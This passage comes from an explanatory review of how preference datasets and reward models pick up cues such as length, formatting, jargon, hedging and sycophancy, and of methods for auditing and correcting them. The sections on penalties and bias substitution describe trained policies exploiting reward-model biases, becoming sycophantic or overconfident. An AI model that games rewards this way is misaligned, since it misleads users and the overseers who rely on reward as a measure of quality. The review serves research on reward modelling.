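The gap was also large in two public reward models that another group trained on a mixture of 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork. Their training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text and might also preserve its biases. These two models are probably among the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. If so, two of those four were also trained on preference data other than Skywork.

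One-word answers about values are very different from length or jargon. But when Christian and colleagues compared the chat versions of the two language models on the "greatest thing ever" question, the symbol that starts bold type distinguished Gemma from Llama the most, followed by "Love". Base models evidently differ in formatting too, and a reward model could inherit those differences.

The base model also affects how well a reward model judges. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different base models, data and settings. Adding Skywork's data helped most with safety and with keeping to the question, while another dataset helped with factual accuracy. In mathematics, the base model mattered most, and reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat some based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

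According to Fein and colleagues, *RewardBench 2* also found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. On its own, this could mean that the family writes better responses. It would be favouritism if, for example, Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's responses higher than Llama-based reward models do.

Malik and colleagues found a related effect when they trained policies. Reward models with high benchmark scores often gave poor results if they came from a different line of models than the policy. A reward model may score text more accurately when it resembles what its base model writes. Bias towards familiar style is another possible reason, but that by itself would not improve coding and the other skills on which the results were measured.

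### Separating the two causes

An experiment could separate the effects of labels from those of pretraining by training reward models from several base models on each of three versions of one dataset. The longer response would usually win in the first version, length would be balanced in the second, and the shorter response would usually win in the third. Counterfactual pairs would then measure each reward model's preference for length.

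If a reward model's preference for a cue comes from the labels, it should change with the version of the dataset and be similar for every base model. If it comes from pretraining, it should differ between base models on every version of the dataset, be visible in their word probabilities before reward training, and shrink as the preference data grow. Both sources could contribute, and a base model might also make some cues easier to learn than others.

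Singhal and colleagues have already done parts of this experiment. They kept the same base model and balanced the labels for length. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, which suggests that it came from the labels. On RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The worse responses in that dataset came from prompts that asked for unhelpful output, so length may have been correlated with other signs of unhelpfulness that balancing did not remove.

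Fein and colleagues' table allows a rougher comparison. The two reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama had different preference training, and their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions differ by 27.5 points. Skywork's Llama and Qwen models of that size shared a training procedure, and their rates differ by 7.1 points. The confidence correlation shows the opposite pattern, differing by 0.08 between the two Llama models and by 0.17 between Skywork's Llama and Qwen models. This would make sense if sycophancy depended more on preference training and calibration more on the base model, but each gap comes from a single pair of reward models, and the two Llama models may differ in more than their data.

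AI labels complicate any such experiment. ArmoRM and GPT-4 were each built on a pretrained model, so a bias that a reward model learns from their labels may come from that pretraining rather than from human raters. Varying the new reward model's base model would not reveal this, because every version would be trained on the same labels. The experiment would also need human labels for the same pairs.

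## How can a preference dataset be audited for cues?

Some tests for cues take minutes on a laptop, while others require paying people for new judgments. The quick tests find features that correlate with the labels, but only new judgments can establish that a feature influences raters. It therefore makes sense to run the quick tests first and use the results to choose what to ask people about.

### Rules with one feature

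The easiest test is to apply a rule such as "pick the longer response" and measure how often it applies (its relevance) and how often it matches the rater's choice when it does (its accuracy). *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) measured both for a set of rules that an AI model applied to LMArena, PRISM and AlpacaEval (a smaller set of 648 comparisons).

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, combine the two numbers into a score:

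strength = κ × relevance

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. If the responses are in random order, κ equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Rule: pick the response that… | Dataset | Relevance (%) | Accuracy (%) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | LMArena | 97.1 | 57.1 | 0.14 |
| is overly lengthy | PRISM | 96.9 | 57.7 | 0.15 |
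| has a numbered list | LMArena | 45.5 | 62.3 | 0.11 |
| has a numbered list | AlpacaEval | 12.2 | 73.4 | 0.06 |
| is overly general and vague | PRISM | 23.1 | 26.1 | −0.11 |

If a coin toss decides the pairs where a rule doesn't apply, the rule's accuracy on the whole dataset exceeds 50% by half of its strength. The list rule is right on 73.4% of the AlpacaEval pairs where it applies, but it raises overall accuracy only from 50% to about 53%.

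The names of the rules can be misleading. It's hard to believe 97% of LMArena's pairs contain an overly lengthy response. The AI model probably picked whichever response was longer. If so, the result doesn't distinguish padding from completeness.

### Counting words

To do a word count, the auditor takes, for each word, the pairs where exactly one response contains it and counts how often that response won. The auditor doesn't need to suspect any particular word beforehand.

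Suppose the word "comprehensive" appears in exactly one response of 400 pairs, and raters chose that response 240 times. The formula that Gardner and colleagues use gives

z = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 400) = 4

For a word picked in advance, this would be very strong evidence, since chance produces a result this extreme about once in 16,000 tries. But if the auditor has tested 5,000 words, the word does not pass the Bonferroni correction. The correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm (5% here) by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about z = 4.4.

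A word that the test doesn't flag can still be a cue. If the true win rate for responses containing "comprehensive" is 60%, a test on 400 pairs will miss the effect about two times in three. The lowest win rate that gets flagged is 0.5 + 4.4 / (2√n), where n is the number of pairs, so it falls as the sample grows.

| Pairs with the word in one response | Lowest win rate that passes (%) |
|---|---|
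| 400 | 61.0 |
| 1,600 | 55.5 |
| 10,000 | 52.2 |
| 100,000 | 50.7 |

With 1,600 pairs and the same 60% win rate, z would be 8 and the word would pass easily. If the win rate fell to 55%, z would be 4 again and the word would still fail. (A larger dataset also contains more words to test, but 20,000 words would raise the threshold only to about 4.7.)

In a very large dataset, even a win rate of 50.7% is statistically significant, so an auditor should report the win rate along with z. Slight cues can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. Words with high z scores raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with low-scoring words.

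The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the words it flags. It ranks the words from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 5,000, and flags every word up to that rank. The p-value for z = 4 is about 0.000063, so the procedure would flag "comprehensive" if at least six other words had smaller p-values. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this procedure and then requires each feature to pass again on held-out data.

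The formula assumes that an irrelevant word wins half the time, which is often wrong for preference data because longer responses are more likely to contain any given word. Suppose the longer response contains "comprehensive" in 80% of the 400 pairs, and wins 60% of the time whether or not it contains the word. The word's expected win rate from length alone is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. Using 56% as the baseline instead of 50% lowers the word's z to 1.6. The formula also treats the 400 choices as independent, which they may not be if one rater made half of them.

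### How much information a cue carries

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, offer a way to measure any part of the input, from a single feature to the whole text. Encrypting a film review leaves all its information in place, but a language model can no longer use it to predict the verdict. Usable information counts only what a particular family of models, V, can extract:

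I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

X is the input and Y is the label. H(Y) is the average −log₂ probability that the best model in V assigns to the correct label when its input is blank. H(Y | X) is the same average when the model receives the input. In practice, the auditor fine-tunes one model with the input and another with an empty string, then compares them on held-out examples.

Each example has its own score, called pointwise V-information (PVI):

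PVI = log₂ p(label | input) − log₂ p(label | blank)

In the imaginary dataset, the longer response wins 80% of the pairs. A model given only which response is longer should assign that response a probability of 0.8, while a model given a blank input assigns each response 0.5. The PVI is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, when the longer response wins and log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits, when it loses. The average is about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1.

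In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) turned this measure into ten kinds of test and applied several to SHP, a dataset that uses upvotes on Reddit comments as preferences. They used T5-base, a small language model, as the model family.

| What the model can learn from | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| The full text | 0.117 |
| The difference in length only | 0.066 |
| The full text, beyond what length gives | 0.069 |
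| The text with the lengths made equal | 0.031 |

A rule that applied to every pair would provide 0.066 bits if it were right about 65% of the time, and 0.117 bits if right about 70%. Length therefore provides much of what T5 can learn from SHP. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, length provides 0.037 bits, as much as a rule that is right about 61% of the time.

The last row of the table is less trustworthy because Zhang and colleagues equalised the lengths by repeating the shorter response, so a model could learn that repeated text marks the originally shorter response. The second and third rows add up to more than the first. This can happen with usable information because stating the length explicitly can help a model that is bad at counting words.

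Testing a dataset only as a whole can miss cues in part of it. Rare words provided 0.006 bits across SHP, below the 0.01 bits that Zhang and colleagues require, but they met that threshold in specialist forums such as askscience.

An auditor can also sort examples by PVI and read the lowest ones. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Ethayarajh and colleagues found "Cynthia chewed." near the bottom, wrongly labelled ungrammatical. In preference data, a low score could come from a careless click or from a sincere but unusual taste. Individual scores are also likely to be noisy. Scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, which contains less usable information, and the preference dataset SHP contains only about an eighth as much as SNLI.

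### Regression on named features

Features such as politeness or flattery are hard to compute, so auditors usually have an AI model label them. A regression can then estimate how strongly each feature predicts which response the annotator chose, holding the others constant, as Sharma and colleagues did with 23 features.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, ran such a regression on a reward model's scores instead of raters' choices. They divided 19 features into two "target" features that the training was meant to teach (helpfulness and harmlessness) and 17 "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, and the regression was

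score = αᵢ + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + β₁₉t₁₉ + error

Each t is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Both texts in pair i share the term αᵢ, so the prompt's effect on the score drops out. Each β, which they call a feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds.

Two versions of a small reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one with it, had different imprints. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without the dataset and 2.09 with it, while that of eloquence was 1.40 without it and 0.81 with it. An auditor who had only the version trained with HH-RLHF might blame the dataset for the model's preference for eloquence, although that preference was stronger in the other version.

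The later version still gave the rejected text a higher score in 26% of the pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. Some of these pairs may have bad labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with them. The AI models may also share a bias that the raters lack, so someone should read a sample of these pairs before calling the labels mistaken.

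Revel and colleagues warn that different AI labellers disagree about some features. Their method also needs a list of features in advance.

### Tools that propose the features

WIMHF, the method Movva and colleagues used, finds features in the differences between response embeddings. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model propose them in words. "Constitutional AI" gives a model written principles for judging responses, and the inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

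1. A language model reads individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, choosing either response or marking the principle as not relevant.
5. The method drops principles that don't help to reproduce the raters' choices or that rarely apply, then ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones.

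The final list is the constitution. To check it, the auditor has a language model judge new pairs by the constitution and counts how often it matches the raters. This is a weak check on ordinary preferences, because a language model already agrees with people fairly often even without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels in AlpacaEval. With a constitution derived from 324 reversed pairs, the model matched 61% of the reversed labels on other pairs, compared with 34% without it, so the constitution had evidently captured something about the labels.

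Different constitutions can reproduce the same choices equally well, and none of them proves what the raters were thinking.

Feedback Forensics can use principles found this way, but its published results use traits its developers chose. An AI model marks which response has more of each trait, and the tool calculates the trait's strength from the raters' choices. In 10,000 LMArena conversations, structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). The AI model may be better at spotting a list than a factual error, which would make correctness look less important than it was.

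The tool is more informative when several kinds of rater have judged the same pairs. In MultiPref, each of about 10,000 pairs has two judgments from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Many people shared the human judging. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert choices, 0.37 for both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. All five sets cover the same responses, so these differences must come from the raters.

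*UNMASK* instead has a language model write each feature as a short piece of code. The model doesn't receive the labels, so it can't invent features to fit them. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting were the dominant cues in the part about staying on topic. In the part about precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features passed. That part may have no surface cues, or the code may not have been able to express them.

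### Searching the reward model

Other tools look for biases in a finished reward model. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines a bias as a feature that raises the reward on average even though a judge usually prefers the version without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, in place of people.

The search begins with a language model that reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes features that seem to earn high scores. Another model rewrites responses with and without each feature. The program keeps the features that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge. A language model then proposes variations on those features, and the cycle repeats. The final step tests the remaining features on new prompts, using rewrites by models from three companies.

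The search found that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, based on Llama 3.1, gives higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words. This finding began with a single typo in one sampled response.

| Step | Feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22 |
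| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3 |

Few people would have thought to test triple spaces as a cue. Of the 17 candidate cues that reached the final test, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

A reward model's preferences can also vary with the topic of the prompt, so an audit that averages over all prompts could miss some of them. On a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold type out of seven formatting features, but when users wanted a how-to guide, it also strongly favoured lists.

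*RewardExplainer* found six candidate biases in another reward model from only 50 pairs, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether small changes significantly reduce a reward model's confidence in the better response. Changing the style of responses did more damage than adding noise to prompts.

These searches don't show that a bias came from the preference labels. To test this for triple spaces, an auditor could check whether responses with odd spacing won more often in the training pairs. If they didn't, the bias probably didn't come from the labels.

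### Held-out raters, datasets and writers

An auditor can train a reward model on some raters' labels and test it on other raters' labels, as the InstructGPT researchers did. The auditor can also test it on responses from language models left out of training. Suppose its accuracy is 72% on new pairs from familiar raters, 70% on pairs from new raters, and 62% on responses from new language models. The two-point drop with new raters suggests that raters' individual habits matter little. The ten-point drop with new language models suggests that the reward model learned which models' responses usually win, but the new models' responses might also be closer in quality. Comparing accuracy for familiar and new models on pairs with similar quality ratings would help to separate these explanations.

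When the test pairs come from another dataset, as in Li and colleagues' work on images, accuracy may drop because the raters had different tastes or instructions, so a drop alone doesn't show that the first dataset has artifacts. None of these tests will detect a preference for length that all the raters and datasets share.

### Repeated pairs and swapped sides

An auditor can measure bias towards one side of the screen by showing raters the same pair again later with the responses swapped. Suppose that in 1,000 such repeats, raters pick the same response 800 times and the same side 200 times. If those 200 came from random clicking, they should split about equally between left and right. If 130 are on the left, that is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected 100, so the raters probably favor the left side.

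Repeated comparisons also measure how noisy the labels are, but they don't show whether a rater judges well, since someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent.

### New judgments of edited pairs

The most expensive test is to show counterfactual pairs to new raters. They should work under the original instructions, interface and time pressure, because people with more time may not be swayed by the same cues.

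The number of judgments needed depends on the size of the effect. About 200 independent judgments give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 52.4% preference, like the one Juzek and Ward found for overused words, takes about 3,400. The judgments should cover many different texts, or the result may reflect peculiarities of a few.

### What a dataset needs to record

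Several of these tests require information that most public releases lack.

| Test | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Do the labels depend on particular raters? | An anonymous ID for each rater |
| Do they depend on who wrote the responses? | The model behind each response |
| Do raters favour one side? | The order in which each rater saw the responses |
| How consistent is each rater? | Repeats of the same pair for the same rater |
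| Do experts and non-experts differ? | Both groups' judgments of the same pairs |

Recording a rater ID, a model name and the order shown takes almost no effort during collection. Sun and colleagues showed that a classifier can sometimes recover the writer from the text, but nobody can reliably recover the rater or the order shown that way. Verhoeven and colleagues' memorisation scores also rely on user IDs. Repeated comparisons take more effort, because each one uses a judgment that could have gone to a new pair.

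### Deciding whether a cue is unwanted

None of these tests can determine whether a predictive feature should count. *UNMASK* comes closest, because it removes a feature from a text while keeping the meaning and checks whether a model's prediction changes. For film reviews, none of the 13 features it could test made a significant difference. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words such as "great" are part of what a sentiment label measures. But the result shows only that the model didn't depend on those words when the rest of the review expressed the same opinion. An AI model also had to decide whether each edit kept the right label, so the test relied on a judgment about what the label should measure.

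Writing down expectations before testing is a sensible precaution. For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues wanted profanity to help predict the label but not to be enough by itself, and the data met both conditions. A developer might expect some link between length and the label on questions that ask for detail, but none on questions with a one-word answer.

Auditors can also ask raters for reasons, as Community Alignment did. A rater who says that a list made a route easier to follow gives a good reason to keep that preference. But a rater misled by a confident tone will probably say that the answer seemed more accurate, so stated reasons are more useful when raters know what influenced them.

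An auditor can also have people judge the pairs again with the feature held equal. To test length, the auditor takes pairs in which the longer response won and has an editor shorten that response to match the other without losing any useful content. One group of new raters judges the edited pairs, and another judges the unedited pairs, since some votes would change even without the edits. If the original winner wins 80% of the unedited pairs and 77% of the edited ones, its content was probably the reason. If it wins only 55% of the edited ones, probably either the raters were responding to length or the editor removed something they valued. Reading the edited pairs should help to tell which.

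In MultiPref, experts' preference for verbose answers was only about a sixth weaker than non-experts'. This is indirect evidence that non-experts didn't prefer these answers mainly because they couldn't judge the content, since experts' preference should then have been much weaker. Experts may use length as a shortcut too, or the longer answers may often have been better.

A developer may not want to train on a preference even if it is sincere and well-informed. For example, a company building a voice assistant might want short answers, while its raters, who read the responses on a screen, prefer long ones. The labels would then accurately record the raters' preferences but still be wrong for that product.

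## What happens when a cue is removed?

Removing a cue tests whether the reward model relied on it, since the model's scores should change if it did. A policy trained on the new scores should then give better answers if the cue was misleading, and worse ones if the cue was a sign of something people want. Some studies only test the reward model on a fixed set of pairs, while others also train a policy.

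### Answers to other people's questions

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues don't target any particular cue. They add training pairs in which cues no longer help to predict the label. Each prompt keeps its own two responses and receives four more, which are the chosen and rejected responses to two other prompts picked at random. Three rules label the pairs:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
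- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

This gives 14 new pairs for every original one, eight with a winner and six ties. When the question is what CPU stands for, both the correct answer, "Central Processing Unit", and a wrong one, "Central Policy Unit", beat "Random Access Memory".

In the eight pairs with a winner, half of the winners had lost their original comparison, and half of the losers had won theirs. A cue such as bold type is therefore about as common among the winners as among the losers. If the longer response won 80% of the original pairs, it would win about half of these eight, and so about 53% of all nine pairs with a winner.

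Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. That left about 1.7 million new pairs to add to the 700,000 originals. They then trained a second reward model on the combined data and compared the two on RewardBench.

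| RewardBench category | Ordinary training (%) | With the new pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

They also used each reward model to pick training pairs for a policy. On AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, and a regression adjusts the result for length. The new policy's length-controlled win rate was 52.49%, up from 33.46% for the old policy. Its unadjusted win rate rose much less, from 41.07% to 43.31%, and its answers were 29% shorter on average.

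These gains could come from removing artifacts, but the new pairs also train the reward model to check whether a response is on topic. Two results suggest that artifacts matter. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses before training. The reward model trained with the new pairs was less likely than the ordinary one to pick responses with this phrase. They also tested ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.29%, nearly four fifths of the same improvement, although its unadjusted win rate fell to 37.13%.

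Other results fit the on-topic explanation better. The largest gain was in Chat Hard, where many of the rejected responses answer a slightly different request from the one in the prompt. The ties teach only that cues don't matter, and leaving them out hardly changed the policy's results (the length-controlled win rate without them was 51.73%). Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from pairs that both balance the cues and teach relevance.

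A further experiment could separate the two effects by adding only pairs that rank a prompt's chosen response above a rejected response to a different prompt. Training on those pairs would reward relevance but leave the cues as unbalanced as before. If the gains remained, they would have had little to do with removing artifacts.

Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, but that would explain only why the reasoning score did not rise, not why it fell by four points. The new pairs may have caused some of the drop, because they reward a wrong solution just for addressing the right problem.

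### Rewriting the losing response

Bharadwaj and colleagues target one cue at a time. They take training pairs in which neither response has the cue, have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it, and keep the rewritten version as the rejected response. They then train existing reward models further on these pairs, together with some ordinary pairs from LMArena.

On average, the share of cases in which the reward models disagreed with the human majority (miscalibration) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often people and reward models preferred the version with the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

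Miscalibration fell for three of the five features, by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models' preference for structure was about as strong as people's, and their preference for agreement was slightly weaker. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection.

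The method makes overcorrection likely because the response with the cue loses in every rewritten pair, though the ordinary pairs from LMArena presumably reduce the effect. Deleting easy examples from NLI data can reverse a cue in the same way. Penalizing jargon roughly matches what people prefer, but penalizing lists does not, so the method works best if someone has first measured people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether the policy's answers would have improved.

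### Subtracting a direction after training

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues work with h, the list of numbers by which a reward model represents a prompt and response just before it computes the score. For length, they average h over long-winded correct solutions and over concise correct ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then remove that direction from each new response:

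h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The strength α is usually 1. If the score is u · h, as in the explicit reward models described earlier, the new score is

u · h′ = u · h − α(p · h)(u · p)

p · h measures how wordy the response is, and u · p is the number of points the reward model gives per unit of wordiness. If these are 3 and 0.5, the correction subtracts 1.5 points. If the reward model penalises wordiness, u · p is negative and the correction adds points. The same procedure can therefore fix both an old reward model that scores long answers too high and a new one that scores them too low.

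The correction worked for length and hedging, and it reduced the effect of answer order in three of the five reward models. After the hedging correction, every reward model gave higher scores to direct answers on questions it could answer correctly and to hedged answers on the others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction.

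Subtraction failed for sycophancy. The direction for agreeing with the user also carries useful information, since agreement is correct when the user is right. Subtracting it lowers the scores for both correct and incorrect agreement, and Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. A preference for a particular language model's style is also hard to remove, because it can come from many features whose effects depend on the prompt.

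A bias is linear in this sense if one direction captures most of it and carries little else that the reward model needs. The distinction rests mainly on which corrections worked, so developers can't use it to predict whether a new bias will be easy to remove. Whether a bias is linear can also depend on the reward model. For statements of confidence, full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama one. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

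### Choosing the most useful ties

Researchers can also teach a reward model that a cue is worthless by showing it two equally good responses that differ only in the cue and labeling the pair a tie. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, a tie doesn't teach the model to treat the cue as a sign of a bad response. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties are worth training on.

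Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. With each response counted as the winner half the time, the loss is

loss = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tie is lowest when m, the gap between the two responses' scores, is 0, and its slope is ½ tanh(m/2). The slope is about 0.05 for a gap of 0.2 and about 0.38 for a gap of 2. If the model already scores the two responses equally, training on the tie has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary preferences first, compute m for every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. They then train a new model on the preferences and the selected ties.

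Two experiments tested this using DPO on a small Llama model. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the second, the safer response usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

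The advantage shrinks as the number of ties approaches the whole pool, so the method mainly saves training effort. It also requires someone to make the ties. In these tasks, a program could swap hotel details or delete emojis without changing the quality of the response. A confident tone is much harder to change this way, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties from natural preference data.

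### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs and labels but reduce the influence of pairs whose ranking seems to depend on surface features. Simple rules edit the chosen response to tone down its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. During training, the program compares the reward model's scores before and after each edit:

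sensitivity = average change in the score gap + μ × share of edits that reverse the ranking

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The number μ sets how much a reversal counts. A pair with a sensitivity of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.7, and no pair's weight falls below 0.1. The reward model never trains on the edited responses, which serve only to measure sensitivity.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3's preference pairs and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on the easy pairs hardly changed. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%.

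On the hard pairs, the smaller model went from usually preferring the wrong answer to doing no better than guessing, which would score 50%. The method therefore reduced the problem but did not solve it.

The timing of the measurements also mattered. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below the result with no weights. Measurements taken before a reward model has learned any preferences can't show which pairs will lead it to rely on a cue. Liu and colleagues, like Bharadwaj and colleagues, tested only reward models and did not train a policy.

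### Does the policy move to another cue?

Cues tend to occur together, and many are partly informative. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing one cue can therefore push a policy towards others. Lamparth and Fein also worked on the method of subtracting directions, so they are partly criticising their own approach.

Their main experiment trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters on the scores of Skywork's newer Llama reward model, minus a penalty for length. They compared no penalty with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, using four training runs for each. As the penalty rose:

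- The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

Confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

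This shows that a length penalty can do serious damage, but it is weaker evidence that the policy moved from one cue to another. The rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model tends to prefer concise wrong answers to wordy correct ones, so the penalty may have worsened an existing overcorrection instead of removing a preference for length.

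Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether a correction will succeed. In their example, every response has three features: length, a second cue and true quality. The reward model rewards all three equally, and the correction removes the reward for length. The outcome then depends on how length is correlated with the other features in the responses of the language model that the policy starts from. On average, each of the other features changes by

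change = −(correlation with length) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty on drift. The table uses β = 1.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with second cue | Change in quality | Change in second cue | Their term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

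Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test responses, so any score on those responses must be the same in every row. Only the starting language model differs. When its longer answers are better, rewarding length happens to improve quality, so removing that reward lowers it.

The terms in the last column are easy to misread because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an unwanted cue as redirection, even a decrease. In the second row, the policy gives better answers with less of both cues, which most developers would call a success. The decrease in the second cue doesn't affect the proof's conclusion, since the proof would work equally well if that cue increased. But a finding of "substitution" under this definition doesn't necessarily mean that a policy has replaced one unwanted cue with another.

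Filtering or reweighting NLI data can also reverse a cue, but researchers can find the reversal by testing a hypothesis-only model again. A fixed test is less reliable for a reward model because a cue that was rare in the test pairs can become common in the policy's answers.

### How to check a correction

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a corrected reward model by using it to pick the best of many responses or in a short training run. They recommend doing this with at least two starting language models from different families. They say developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, and should try weaker versions of the correction if quality falls. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too strong, but if none does, it probably removed something useful.

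Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score doesn't change the rankings, but it has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty on drift.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence they ask for. *RRM*, for instance, reports the quality and length of the policy's answers but not their confidence or sycophancy. Seventeen of the 30 had some measure of the policy's true quality, and in five of those 17, true quality fell in at least one setting.

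They also retested an earlier correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models preferred shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. The within-prompt result matters more because a policy gains reward by writing a higher-scoring answer to the prompt it is given.

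Some evidence suggests displacement isn't inevitable. Fein and colleagues used their length correction to pick the best of 64 answers, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of five reward models. On school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Neither test measured confidence or sycophancy, so another cue could still have increased.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this more directly in a study of sycophancy. They examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In their own training experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to the user, although one might expect a penalty that favors shorter answers to make the policy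 more sycophantic.
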